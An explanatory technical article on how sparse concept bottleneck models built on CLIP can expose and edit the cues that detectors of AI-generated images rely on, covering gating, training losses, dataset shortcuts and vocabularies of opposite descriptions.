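# How sparse concept bottlenecks expose and control the cues a detector uses, and how their vocabularies are chosen

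## What is a concept bottleneck, and why put one in a detector?

A concept bottleneck is a layer in a classifier that reduces an image to a list of scores, each with a human-readable name, and passes only those scores to the final decision. A bird classifier with such a layer would first score the image on phrases like "black wings" and "hooked beak", then predict the species from those scores alone. Researchers developed the idea in general image recognition and have more recently tried it on detectors of AI-generated images, which are classifiers that label an image "synthetic" or "real".

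Detectors could benefit from a concept bottleneck, because a good test score doesn't show which cues a detector used. A detector may respond to traces of the generator. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues, 2023) explains that every generation model leaves a faint "fingerprint" in its images, and that averaging the noise in a few hundred of them reveals it. The detector may instead respond to photographic style, if the synthetic images in the training set happen to be cleaner and better framed than the real ones, or to an accident in how someone assembled the dataset.

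The best-documented accident concerns file formats. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, examined GenImage, a large benchmark whose real photographs are JPEG files and whose synthetic images are uncompressed PNG files. A detector can classify many of these images correctly by detecting compression. When they compressed the synthetic images, their detectors labelled many more of them "real". Compression might also have erased the generator's traces, so they repeated the test on real face photographs in PNG format. A detector trained on Midjourney images labelled 80% of the uncompressed photographs correctly, 95% after light compression and 100% after heavy compression. Real photographs have no generator traces to lose, so compression itself must have made the detector more likely to label them "real". Image size was a second giveaway. Removing both biases from the data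 raised accuracy across generators by more than 11 percentage points for two standard architectures.

The problem persists even though it is well known. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) describes a test corpus in which all the real images share one JPEG quantisation table (the numbers that set how coarsely JPEG rounds) and all the synthetic ones share another, so a program could separate the two classes from the file headers alone. Researchers can only remove the shortcuts they know about. *How Noise Benefits AI-generated Image Detection* (2025) lists known shortcuts in file type, image content and frequency patterns, and warns that detectors can still overfit to unknown ones.

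This matters most when a new generator appears, because fingerprints change with the generator and dataset accidents may not recur. In *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) took four recent detectors with accuracies of 91–98% on older benchmarks and tested them on images from two current generators. Accuracy fell to 57–83% on GPT Image2 and 72–81% on Nano Banana2. They also shrank, recompressed and blurred the test images, so the change of generator may not account for the whole drop. In *SciFigDetect* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic scientific figures, a detector that caught 95% of the figures from a GPT model caught only 12% of those from Nano Banana. A cue is any property of an image that could help a detector decide, and someone who knew which cues these detectors depended on might have predicted some of these failures.

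### CLIP and the linear detector

A trained image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that pictures with similar content tend to get similar lists. CLIP does this for pictures and texts together. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet and trained two encoders side by side, one for images and one for text. Each training step embeds a batch of 32,768 images and their texts, then raises the similarity of each image to its own text and lowers the similarity of the more than one billion wrong pairings.

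"Similarity" here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For embeddings of length 1, it equals their inner product, so (0.6, 0.8) and (1, 0) have a similarity of 0.6.

The result is a shared space in which one can compare any picture with any phrase. Radford and colleagues used it to classify pictures by embedding the picture and the class names, then picking the nearest name. On ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, this matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 network without using any of the 1.28 million labelled images used to train that network. The same method works in principle for phrases such as "film grain" or "clean framing", and concept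 bottlenecks for detectors rely on it.

CLIP also makes a detector possible with hardly any training. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023) presents the basic recipe: freeze CLIP's image encoder, put a single linear layer on top, and train only that layer to separate real from synthetic. In the notation of Willi, Mathys and Graber (2026), in *Synthetic Image Detection with CLIP*, whose experiments are the main case in what follows, the linear detector computes

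z = wᵀh + b,  p = σ(z)

where h is the image embedding, w a list of learned weights and b a constant. The raw score z is the logit. The function σ squeezes it into a probability p that the image is synthetic: a logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives about 0.88, and a logit of −2 about 0.12. Very little data will do. Cozzolino and colleagues fitted a similar linear classifier and got good rankings with as few as ten real and ten synthetic images, with gains levelling off around 10,000 of each.

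Willi and colleagues' detector is about as simple as a classifier gets. It takes the 1,024 numbers that CLIP computes just before projecting an image into the 768-dimensional shared space, and gives each one a weight. It is still opaque because none of those numbers has a name.

### Two ways to score a ranking

Most of the results below use one of two metrics, AUROC or mAP, and an example with four images can illustrate both. Suppose a detector gives two synthetic images scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two real images scores of 0.6 and 0.1.

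AUROC is the chance that a random synthetic image scores higher than a random real one. The synthetic image scores higher in three of the four synthetic–real pairs (the exception is a synthetic image at 0.4 and a real one at 0.6), so AUROC is 0.75.

To compute average precision, we go down the ranking from the top, take the share of images so far that are synthetic at each synthetic image, and average these shares. The share is one out of one at the score of 0.9 and two out of three at 0.4, so the average precision is 0.83. Mean average precision (mAP) here is the average of this figure over generators. If a second generator's images ranked second and fourth out of four, their average precision would be 0.5, and the mAP over both generators would be 0.67.

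Unlike accuracy, AUROC and average precision don't require a threshold between "real" and "synthetic". Cozzolino and colleagues found that the best threshold shifts for unfamiliar generators, so accuracy can drop even when the detector still ranks images well. Random scores produce an AUROC of 0.5. For average precision, the chance level depends on the share of synthetic images in the test set, which makes an mAP figure harder to judge on its own.

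Averages over generators can also hide large differences between them. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) reports that the detector RIGID has an AUROC of 0.90 on images from BigGAN but 0.40 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, where it ranks real images above synthetic ones more often than the reverse. The linear detector of Willi and colleagues similarly has an mAP of 0.92 on test images like those it trained on and 0.42 on an older benchmark.

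### Where the bottleneck came from

Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, wanted to recognise animals for which they had no training pictures. They used a layer of attributes, such as shape and colour, that a system can learn from one set of animals and reuse on another. They assembled over 30,000 pictures of 50 kinds of animal, with a table linking each kind to 85 attributes. Their best-known method estimates the probability of each attribute in a picture and combines these into probabilities for the classes. *Zero-Shot Object Recognition System based on Topic Model* (2014) reports that this method was 41.4% accurate on ten kinds of animal absent from training, compared with 10% for guessing.

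That was a real gain, but the method had two weaknesses. It treats attributes as independent, which *Label-Embedding for Image Classification* (2015) calls generally incorrect (an animal with fins probably also swims). The second weakness has lasted longer. Panousis and Marcos (2026) recall in *Clarity* that attribute classifiers often scored well on properties they could not have seen, by picking up on context that tends to go with them.

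Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived the design for modern neural networks and named it. Their model has the form f(g(x)), where g maps an image x to concept scores and f maps those scores to the answer. They tested it on grading arthritis in knee x-rays, with 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and on telling apart 200 bird species, with 112 attributes. The x-ray model was slightly more accurate than a standard network. The bird model got 24% of the birds wrong when f and g were trained separately and about 20% when they were trained together, which let the concepts shift slightly to suit the task. A standard network got 17.5% wrong.

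The design lets a radiologist who disagrees with a concept score overwrite it and see the grade change. It also gave some protection against spurious correlations in the training data. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The standard network got 63% wrong and the bottleneck models 48–50%. They credit the improvement to many species sharing each concept, so that each concept appears against many backgrounds. A detector has only two classes, so it is doubtful how far this protection carries over, and Koh and colleagues do not expect an arbitrary set of concepts to help.

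Somebody has to label the concepts in the training images, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) still names this as an obstacle. Detectors face a further difficulty because nobody has a list of concepts for synthetic images comparable to the signs of arthritis that radiologists already agree on.

Vision-language models such as CLIP removed the need for concept labels. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3 to list the features of each class, filtered the phrases, and had CLIP score every training image against every phrase. They then trained a layer on top of an existing network so that each unit tracks CLIP's score for one phrase, and discarded the units that tracked their phrase poorly. A final layer with only 25 to 35 nonzero weights per class classifies the image. The model reached 72.0% accuracy on ImageNet, against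 76.1% for the standard network. A simpler version skips the trained concept layer and uses CLIP's similarities as concept scores. The concept models for detectors use this version and add learned gates that switch off most concepts for each image.

Vision-language models allow any phrase to be used as a concept, but this flexibility also creates problems. Oikarinen and colleagues needed 4,505 concepts for ImageNet, far more than anyone will read. Without labels for "film grain", nothing in training forces the unit with that name to track film grain. Panousis and Marcos conclude that the move to vision-language models reduced interpretability, and they show that such models can stay accurate while relying on concepts that are wrong for the image.

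### Seeing, checking and changing a cue

People who ask for an interpretable detector may want different things. Some want a readable list of the cues that counted for and against an image. Others want to check that list, for example by testing whether the score named "film grain" tracks film grain and whether the verdict depends on it. Others want to change the cues, for instance by removing one that comes from the dataset.

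A concept bottleneck lists the concepts a detector uses by construction, but it does not verify that each score measures the concept it is named after. Margeloiu and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, traced concept scores back to the image and found that the concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful there, even though the models were trained on concept labels. One reason is leakage, in which information about the target label passes through the concept layer in a way the concept names do not describe. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* points out that leakage undermines both the interpretation of the concepts and the effect of editing them.

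The compression experiment by Grommelt and colleagues is a good model for checking whether a detector relies on a particular cue. They changed only the compression of real photographs and saw the detector's output change. They didn't need a bottleneck for this, but they had to suspect compression first. A list of named cues may be most useful for suggesting which properties to test.

To change a cue in a bottleneck, the user sets a concept score by hand and reruns the last step. In the x-ray model of Koh and colleagues, correcting just two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. Such an edit changes a number inside the model and leaves the image alone, so it may do very little if the same information also reaches the decision under another name. Grommelt and colleagues changed their detectors' cues by rebuilding the training data, which is more work but does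 not depend on any names being right.

A model that decides through concepts differs from an explanation fitted afterwards to some other model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that when the stakes are high, people should build models that are interpretable from the start, because explaining black boxes tends to perpetuate bad practice. Koh and colleagues measured part of this difference by training probes, which are small linear classifiers, to recover the concepts from the inner layers of a standard network. On the birds, the probes got 9% of concepts wrong, against 3% for the bottleneck. Even a perfect probe would show only that the information is present in the network, not whether the network uses it, and would give the user nothing to edit.

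Willi and colleagues study a linear detector and a separate sparse concept model. For the linear detector, they measure which named cues rise and fall with the logit, and they state that such a correlation does not show that the detector uses the cue. They trained the concept model on the real and synthetic labels, not on the linear detector's scores, so its concepts explain only its own decisions. An operator who wants to know why the linear detector flagged a photograph cannot find the answer in the concept model. The operator would have to use the concept model as the detector instead, which lowers mAP from 0.92 to between 0.85 and 0.88 on Willi and colleagues' own dataset.

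## How does a sparse concept layer turn an image into a decision?

The concept models that Willi and colleagues trained as detectors follow a design for general image classification from *Sparse Linear Concept Discovery Models* (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023), which builds on CLIP. CLIP stays frozen, and training adjusts only two matrices. One sets how much each concept counts for each class, and the other determines which concepts count at all for a given image.

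### Similarities, gates and weights

Take N images and a vocabulary of M concepts. CLIP embeds them all in the shared space, and the model computes the cosine similarity of every image with every concept. The results form a matrix S with one row per image and one column per concept. The simplest possible classifier puts one linear layer on top:

Y = S W_c

W_c has one row per concept and one column per class, and Y holds a raw score for each image and class. This model is already a concept bottleneck, but every concept contributes to every decision, so explaining one image takes as many terms as there are concepts in the vocabulary.

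Panousis and colleagues therefore add a matrix Z of gates, with the same shape as S. An entry of Z is 1 if the concept counts for that image and 0 if it doesn't. The output becomes

Y = (S ⊙ Z) W_c

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, so that a closed gate replaces a similarity with zero. A detector has only one output, which shrinks W_c to a single column. The logit of one image is then a plain sum over the concepts:

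a = s₁z₁w₁ + s₂z₂w₂ + … + s_M z_M w_M

Each term is the contribution of one concept, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit. Willi and colleagues' formula has no constant term, so an image whose gates are all closed gets a logit of 0, which corresponds to a probability of 0.5.

The gates have to come from somewhere. Learning a separate set for each training image would take a lot of storage and would leave a new image with no gates. The model instead computes them from the image embedding e, using a second learned matrix W_s that has one row of weights per concept:

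π_m = σ(w_s,m · e)

The sigmoid function σ turns a logit into a probability. Gate m is sampled at random and is open with probability π_m.

This formula doesn't use the concept's text embedding, so each gate is in effect a small linear classifier with no tie to the concept's name. Most of the learned weights are in the gates. With 768-dimensional embeddings and the 168 pairs of opposites that Willi and colleagues use as one vocabulary, W_c has 168 weights and W_s has 129,024. A user who reads the contributions sees the 168 weights in W_c, but those in W_s may let the model use cues that the concept names don't describe.

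Panousis and colleagues point out that the gates can remove a concept that CLIP wrongly matches to an image, but cannot add one that CLIP misses. If the similarity is zero, multiplying it by an open gate still gives zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a detector has four concepts, with phrases taken from Willi and colleagues' vocabulary and invented numbers.

| Concept | Similarity s | Gate probability π | Gate z | Weight w | Contribution |
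|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| glitch artifacts | 0.22 | 0.97 | 1 | +15 | +3.3 |
| balanced saturation | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1 | +6 | +1.2 |
| muted palette | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1 | −8 | −2.0 |
| heavy vignetting | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 | −10 | 0 |

The logit is 3.3 + 1.2 − 2.0 = 2.5, which gives a predicted probability of 0.92 that the image is synthetic. A user could see that glitch artifacts and balanced saturation raised this probability, a muted palette lowered it, and heavy vignetting had no effect.

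The arithmetic behind that sentence is exact, but it shows only that CLIP gave the phrase a similarity of 0.22 and that training gave it a large weight, not that the image has glitches. The last clause is more misleading. If the gate for heavy vignetting had been open, it would have contributed −1.8, making the logit 0.7 and the probability 0.67. Closing the gate therefore changed the probability considerably, and the reason it closed lies in W_s, which isn't expressed in words.

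### Training the gates

The model has to classify well while keeping most gates closed. For each image, training minimises

L = CE(y, ŷ) + β Σ_m KL(π_m ‖ α)

CE is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is small when the predicted probabilities ŷ favour the correct label y. The number α is the prior, a fixed and very low probability that any gate is open. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the gate's actual probability is from that prior:

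KL(π ‖ α) = π log(π/α) + (1 − π) log((1 − π)/(1 − α))

The sparsity weight β sets how much this divergence counts relative to accuracy. The 2023 paper has a minus sign before the penalty, which would be correct if the objective were maximised and the classification term were also negated. Minimising the formula as printed would favour gates that diverge from the prior. Willi and colleagues use a plus sign.

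Panousis and colleagues set both α and β to 0.0001 in their main experiments. With that prior, a gate that is certain to be open has a divergence of 9.2, a gate at 0.5 has 3.9 and a gate at 0.01 has 0.04. After multiplying by β, a fully open gate adds about 0.0009 to the loss. One ImageNet test image in the paper had about 217 open gates, which would add about 0.2 in total if all of them were certain to open. Raising the probability of the correct class from 50% to 61% would lower the loss by the same amount. A concept can therefore stay open on modest evidence of usefulness. Taken literally, α implies fewer than one open gate per ImageNet image, so it does not serve as a target for the number of open gates.

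Coin flips cause a technical problem. Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which nudges each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, and a gate that jumps from 0 to 1 has no slope to follow. The usual remedy comes from Maddison, Mnih and Teh (2016), in *The Concrete Distribution*, who replace the coin flip with a continuous approximation during training:

ẑ = σ((log(π/(1 − π)) + L) / τ),  L = log U − log(1 − U)

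U is a random number between 0 and 1, and the temperature τ controls how close ẑ comes to 0 or 1. The gate for "muted palette" has π = 0.6, and Panousis and colleagues use a temperature of 0.1. With these values, ẑ is 0.98 if U is 0.5, and 0.01 if U is 0.3. At a temperature of 1, a U of 0.3 would instead give 0.39, which leaves the gate partly open. At any temperature, ẑ lands above one half with probability exactly π, so the approximation preserves the original probability that the gate opens. Because ẑ changes smoothly with π, the loss now has a slope with respect to W_s. However, as Maddison and colleagues acknowledge, the gradients are slightly biased for the true on-off model.

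The term log(π/(1 − π)) is the log-odds that the gate is open. The appendix of the 2023 paper prints log π instead, which would stop any gate from opening more than half the time, so a reimplementation should use the log-odds form from Maddison and colleagues.

### At test time

After training, the model drops the approximation and the gates are binary again. In the 2023 model they are still random, and the model samples them for each test image before computing the output. In the worked example, the gate for "muted palette" would be open in 60% of runs. When it is closed, the logit is 4.5 instead of 2.5, the probability is 0.99, and the explanation has one concept fewer. The same photograph could therefore get different explanations on different runs.

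The same researchers (Panousis, Ienco and Marcos, 2023) addressed this in a follow-up, *Coarse-to-Fine Concept Bottleneck Models*, by dropping the coin flip at test time and counting a concept as active whenever its gate probability exceeds 0.05. Each image then has a single explanation. The threshold is so low that a gate at 0.06 counts as fully open, although it was closed in most of the training draws from which W_c learned its weights. Panousis and Marcos later removed this mismatch between training and testing by freezing W_s after training and retraining W_c on the thresholded gates.

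### What the gates did in 2023

Panousis and colleagues tested the model on five image collections: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes), CUB (200 bird species), Places365 (scenes) and ImageNet. They used the vocabularies that Oikarinen and colleagues had made for Label-Free bottlenecks. The table below shows the results with ViT-B/16, the stronger of their two CLIP encoders. The last column gives the average number of active concepts, calculated by multiplying their average share by the vocabulary size.

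| Dataset | Concepts | Accuracy without gates | Accuracy with gates | Share of concepts active | Active per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 94.5% | 95.3% | 1.7% | about 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 79.0% | 80.5% | 3.4% | about 28 |
| CUB | 211 | 75.1% | 79.5% | 13.4% | about 28 |
| Places365 | 2,202 | 54.4% | 52.6% | 8.0% | about 176 |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 77.9% | 79.3% | 7.0% | about 314 |

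Accuracy rose on four of the five datasets even though the gated model uses only one concept in ten. With the other encoder, a ResNet-50, the gain on CUB was even larger, from 64.7% to 72.3%. This is probably partly because the gated model is a more powerful classifier. Without gates, the output is a linear function of the image embedding, computed through the concept vectors. The gates add a second route for the embedding, through W_s, and the model multiplies the results of the two routes.

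But accuracy doesn't always improve. It fell on Places365 with both encoders. In their coarse-to-fine paper, Panousis and colleagues reran the model with class names as the vocabulary, and gates lowered accuracy on CUB from 80.3% to 78.9% but raised it on ImageNet from 75.2% to 76.6%. In the same paper, an ordinary linear classifier on the same CLIP embeddings, without concepts, reached 81.9% on CUB and 79.4% on ImageNet.

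On CIFAR-100, the 2023 model with a ViT-B/16 encoder beats the Label-Free bottleneck by 15 points, but the Label-Free model used the weaker ResNet-50 encoder. When both use ResNet-50, the 2023 model scores 67.6% and the Label-Free model scores 65.3%.

An explanation that lists two concepts per image is much easier to read than one that lists 314. "Sparse" here means using a small share of the vocabulary, which can still be too many concepts for anyone to read through when the vocabulary is very large.

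### Sparse weights instead of sparse images

The Label-Free bottleneck of Oikarinen and colleagues gives every image a score for every concept and makes the class weights sparse instead. Each unit in its concept layer learns to track CLIP's scores for one phrase. Training standardises both sets of scores across the images, cubes them so that the strongest matches dominate, and maximises their cosine similarity. The method then discards any unit whose similarity on held-out images is below 0.45.

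The final layer is then trained to minimise the classification loss plus an "elastic net" penalty, 99% of which falls on the absolute size of the weights. This penalty pushes weak weights to exactly zero, leaving 25 to 35 per class, or between 0.7% and 15% of all weights, depending on vocabulary size. To measure how using named concepts affects accuracy, Oikarinen and colleagues fitted equally sparse weights to the unnamed features of the underlying network. The resulting classifier was about two points more accurate than the bottleneck on ImageNet and about five points less accurate on Places365.

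Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou had used the same sparse final layer with simpler concept scores in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022). They represent each concept as a direction in an existing network's embedding space and measure how far an image's embedding extends along it. The direction can be CLIP's embedding of a phrase, or it can come from a linear classifier trained on about 50 pairs of pictures to separate those with the concept from those without it.

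One test by Yuksekgonul and colleagues resembles a detector's task because it has two classes, benign and malignant skin lesions. With only eight dermatological concepts, the bottleneck had an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the original network. The gap widened on lesions from another collection, where the bottleneck scored 0.736 and the original network 0.821. The eight concept directions came from labelled images, and the researchers warn that CLIP is less reliable for specialised concepts such as "blue-whitish veil". Some of the vocabulary for synthetic images may be similarly specialised.

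When the concept vocabulary is too poor, one can fit the bottleneck, then train a second linear classifier directly on the embedding and add its output to correct the errors. On CIFAR-100 this raised accuracy from 52% to 68%, close to the original model's 70%. The correction doesn't use named concepts, so the more a prediction depends on it, the less the concepts explain.

If a detector has one output and sparse weights, it applies the same thirty or so concepts to every image, so a person can review the whole list once, before anyone uses the detector. With gates, the list changes from image to image. Panousis and colleagues consider that flexibility an advantage, since a fixed list per class may not suit an unusual example, but it also means that no single short list describes the detector.

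### Rebuilding the embedding from words

SpLiCE, which Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, introduced, starts from a different question. The gated model looks for concepts that help with a label. SpLiCE looks for a few words whose embeddings add up to the embedding of the image, and no label is involved. It finds the list of coefficients w that minimises

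‖Cw − e‖² + 2λ Σ_m w_m,  with every w_m ≥ 0

where the columns of C are the text embeddings of the vocabulary and e is the image embedding. The first term measures the reconstruction error, and the second pushes most coefficients to zero. The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of a large web dataset, after filtering. Bhalla and colleagues forbid negative coefficients because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. They also subtract the average image embedding from the images and the average concept embedding from the words, since CLIP places pictures and texts in separate regions of the shared space and no sum of words would otherwise reach a picture.

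The result typically has 5 to 20 words per image. Classifying with the embedding rebuilt from these words keeps much of CLIP's accuracy on ordinary object recognition. However, the rebuilt embedding is a poor copy of the original, often no closer to it than a reconstruction from random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to non-semantic information in CLIP's embeddings that common words cannot express. Losing that information is harmless for recognising dogs but could be serious for detecting synthetic images, because it may well include subtle traces of a generator.

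Later designs combine these methods. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) describes a bottleneck that rebuilds the embedding from a selected set of concepts, with a linear classifier trained on the rebuilt embedding. In *Sparse Concept Bottleneck Models*, Semenov, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) insert a trained layer between CLIP's concept scores and the classifier and make its output sparse. One variant does this with a loss related to the relaxation described above. They report 80.0% accuracy on CUB.

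| Design | What is mostly zero | Usual number left | Does the list change with the image? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated model | the gates of one image | 2 to 314 per image in the 2023 tests | yes |
| Label-Free and Post-hoc | the weights of one class | 25 to 35 per class (Label-Free) | no, only the scores do |
| SpLiCE | the coefficients that rebuild one embedding | 5 to 20 per image | yes |

The numbers in the third column are not directly comparable, and the papers also use "sparsity" in opposite senses. In the 2023 paper, a sparsity of 13.4% means that 13.4% of concepts are active, whereas Panousis and Marcos use the word for the share that is inactive. Their 2026 paper does compare gates and sparse weights by the same measure. For the models with sparse weights, it counts a concept as active in an image if its score times its weight exceeds a threshold. All models used the same CLIP encoder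 and the same vocabulary, the 312 bird attributes that human annotators had marked in each CUB picture. At the setting that best balanced accuracy, sparsity and correctness, the gated model was 76% accurate with about 14 active concepts per image, the Label-Free model 70% with about 12, and the Post-hoc model 56% with about 52.

The annotations can also be used to check whether the active concepts were really in the picture. In the gated model, 18% of the active concepts were present, compared with 17% for Label-Free and 11% for Post-hoc. Panousis and Marcos caution that the last two methods were designed for much larger vocabularies. All three models were also limited by relying on CLIP for their concept scores. When Panousis and Marcos replaced the gated model's scores with the output of a predictor trained on the annotations, the share rose to 54% while accuracy stayed at about 77%.

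## How does a vocabulary of opposites work?

Willi and colleagues use a vocabulary of 168 photographic attributes, each with a positive and a negative description, such as "sharp detail" and "blurry detail". Each pair forms one concept, whose score depends on which description an image matches better. The researchers fixed the list before training and did not tune it for detection.

ChatGPT supplied the candidate attributes and pairs. The prompt asked for photographic and perceptual cues, such as colour, lens effects and technique, and discouraged words for objects. This should limit the concepts to how a picture looks, so that a detector can't learn, for example, that a dataset's synthetic images contain more dogs. Some concepts probably still correlate with what a picture shows. One entry describes smooth long-exposure motion, and captions that mention long exposure presumably often accompany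 pictures of waterfalls and night traffic.

Willi and colleagues give these examples:

| Attribute | Positive description | Negative description | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| saturation | balanced saturation | oversaturation | colour |
| vibrance | high vibrance | muted palette | colour |
| vignetting | subtle vignetting | heavy vignetting | lens |
| glitch artifacts | no glitch artifacts | glitch artifacts | other |

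### From two prompts to one score

A template turns each description into a prompt. CLIP's text encoder then embeds the positive prompt as t⁺ and the negative prompt as t⁻, both scaled to length 1. The cue direction v is their difference, rescaled to length 1:

v = (t⁺ − t⁻) / ‖t⁺ − t⁻‖

The cue score of an image with embedding e is the inner product c = e · v. Multiplying this out gives

c = (e · t⁺ − e · t⁻) / ‖t⁺ − t⁻‖

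which is the image's similarity to the positive prompt minus its similarity to the negative prompt, divided by the distance between the prompts.

In a two-dimensional example, the positive prompt has the embedding t⁺ = (0.8, 0.6), the negative prompt has t⁻ = (0.6, 0.8), and an image has (0.9, 0.436). The image's similarity is 0.98 to the positive prompt and 0.89 to the negative one. Both are high, so someone who saw only the second number might conclude that the negative description fits. Subtracting t⁻ from t⁺ gives (0.2, −0.2), and dividing that by its length, 0.28, gives the cue direction (0.71, −0.71). The image's cue score is its dot product with this direction, 0.33. An image at (0.436, 0.9) would score −0.33.

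In the gated concept model, cue scores replace similarities to single phrases. CLIP's image-text similarities are nearly always positive, but cue scores can have either sign, so a user has to read each score together with its weight. For example, a negative score with a negative weight raises the logit. The attribute names can also mislead, since a positive score on "glitch artifacts" points towards "no glitch artifacts".

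### Why subtraction helps

Opposites tend to have similar embeddings because people use them in the same contexts. *Discovering Differences in the Representation of People using Contextualized Semantic Axes* (2022) points out that a word can be a nearest neighbour of its antonym. "Sharp detail" and "blurry detail" both describe the detail in a photograph, and an ordinary photograph may match both fairly well.

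Subtracting one prompt's embedding from the other's removes what the two share. If m is the average of the two embeddings and d is half their difference, then t⁺ = m + d and t⁻ = m − d, so t⁺ − t⁻ = 2d. The shared part m includes the contribution of the common words and the template, and most of the offset between text and image embeddings in CLIP's shared space.

Adding an opposite prompt can give a detector a reference point that it would otherwise lack. In *Unleashing the Potential of Vision-Language Models for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, Cai, Tan and colleagues (2026) used text embeddings as the starting weights of a linear detector, then trained it on labelled images. They used Perception Encoder, a newer model of the same type as CLIP. When the detector started from "AI generated" minus "a real photo" and its threshold was zero, it was 96.3% accurate on images from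 social media and other online sources and 95.2% accurate on standard benchmarks. When it started from "AI generated" alone, many real photographs also got positive scores, so the threshold had to move. They tried two thresholds, but neither worked well on both kinds of test. One gave 77.1% accuracy on the online images and 95.1% on the benchmarks, and the other gave 96.6% and 87.7%.

Subtraction magnifies small differences when the two prompts are very close. The formula divides the gap between the image's two similarities by the distance between the prompts, √(2 − 2 t⁺ · t⁻). The prompts in the example have a similarity of 0.96, so this multiplies the gap by about 3.5. At a similarity of 0.99, the factor would be about 7. The resulting direction has length 1 however little the prompts differ, and one cannot tell from the score whether that direction reflects a real contrast or an accident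 of wording.

### From questionnaires to images

The idea of a vocabulary of opposites comes from the semantic differential, a questionnaire that the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues developed in the 1950s to measure what a word or idea means to people. *The POLAR Framework* (Mathew, Sikdar and colleagues, 2020) describes a participant rating a word such as "love" on a series of scales with opposite ends, such as rivalry and friendship, by ticking one of seven spaces on each scale.

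*SemAxis* (An, Kwak and Ahn, 2018) does something similar without participants. It uses word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers learned from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. It subtracts one antonym's embedding from the other's and scores any third word by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the difference. The cue score has the same form, with an image in place of the third word.

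Mathew and colleagues used the same differences but a different score. They solved for a word's positions on all the axes at once, so that multiplying each axis by the word's position on it and adding the results gives back the original embedding. The cue score treats each axis separately, so if two axes overlap, both scores include the part they share. Mathew and colleagues also checked their axes against human judgement. For each of 100 words, they mixed the five axes on which the word scored most strongly with five weak ones and asked three people to pick the five that described it best. Their first choice was among the strong axes 88% of the time, against 50% by chance. Beyond the top two or three axes, the three people often disagreed.

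The use of paired opposites with images began with assessing picture quality. *Exploring CLIP for Assessing the Look and Feel of Images* (2022) introduced CLIP-IQA, which compares an image's similarity to "Good photo." with its similarity to "Bad photo." and needs no human-rated images. The method also works with other adjectives, and Willi and colleagues describe their attributes as in the style of CLIP-IQA.

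### Are the descriptions really opposites?

The formula works with any two prompts, so someone has to check that they are opposites. An and colleagues took candidate pairs from a public database of word relations and had crowdworkers check each one, which removed pairs such as "5" and "3", or "have" and "has". Mathew and colleagues relied on existing lists of antonyms, and their five strongest axes for the word "apple" included apple–orange and company–loneliness. Willi and colleagues used suggestions from ChatGPT and describe no comparable check.

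Some of the pairs are not strict opposites. One contrasts too much saturation with balanced saturation, so a washed-out photograph, which has too little, matches neither description and has no obvious place on the scale. Another pair of prompts describes subtle and heavy vignetting (a darkening towards the corners), which differ only in degree, so a picture without vignetting has no clear place either.

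Even true opposites can make a poor axis. An and colleagues built 100 versions of a positive–negative axis, each from one positive and one negative word, and tested how well each version separated pleasant words from unpleasant ones. The AUROC was 0.92 for "good" and "bad" but only 0.67 for "happy" and "evil", and the average was 0.78. Averaging each pole with its ten nearest words raised the mean only to 0.81 but lifted the worst result above 0.71. Wording also mattered in the CLIP-IQA experiments on images, where "Good/Bad" agreed better with human ratings than "High quality/Low quality", and the sentence around the adjective also had a significant effect. Willi and colleagues use a single prompt for each pole, so some of their cue scores may depend heavily on how ChatGPT happened to phrase the pair.

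### What a score near zero means

In the two-dimensional example, an image at (0.71, 0.71) has a similarity of 0.99 to both prompts and a cue score of zero. A portrait with a sharp face and a blurred background might be like this. With a third dimension, an image could be at right angles to both prompts, so that both similarities and the cue score would be zero. A plain white image might be like this. The cue score can't distinguish the two images, although the similarities used to calculate it could.

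Osgood's scales have the same limitation, since a tick in the middle means only that there is no clear relation. *FrameAxis* (2020), which applies antonym axes to whole texts, deals with this by calculating two quantities for each axis. Bias measures which pole a text leans towards, and intensity measures how much the text uses the axis at all.

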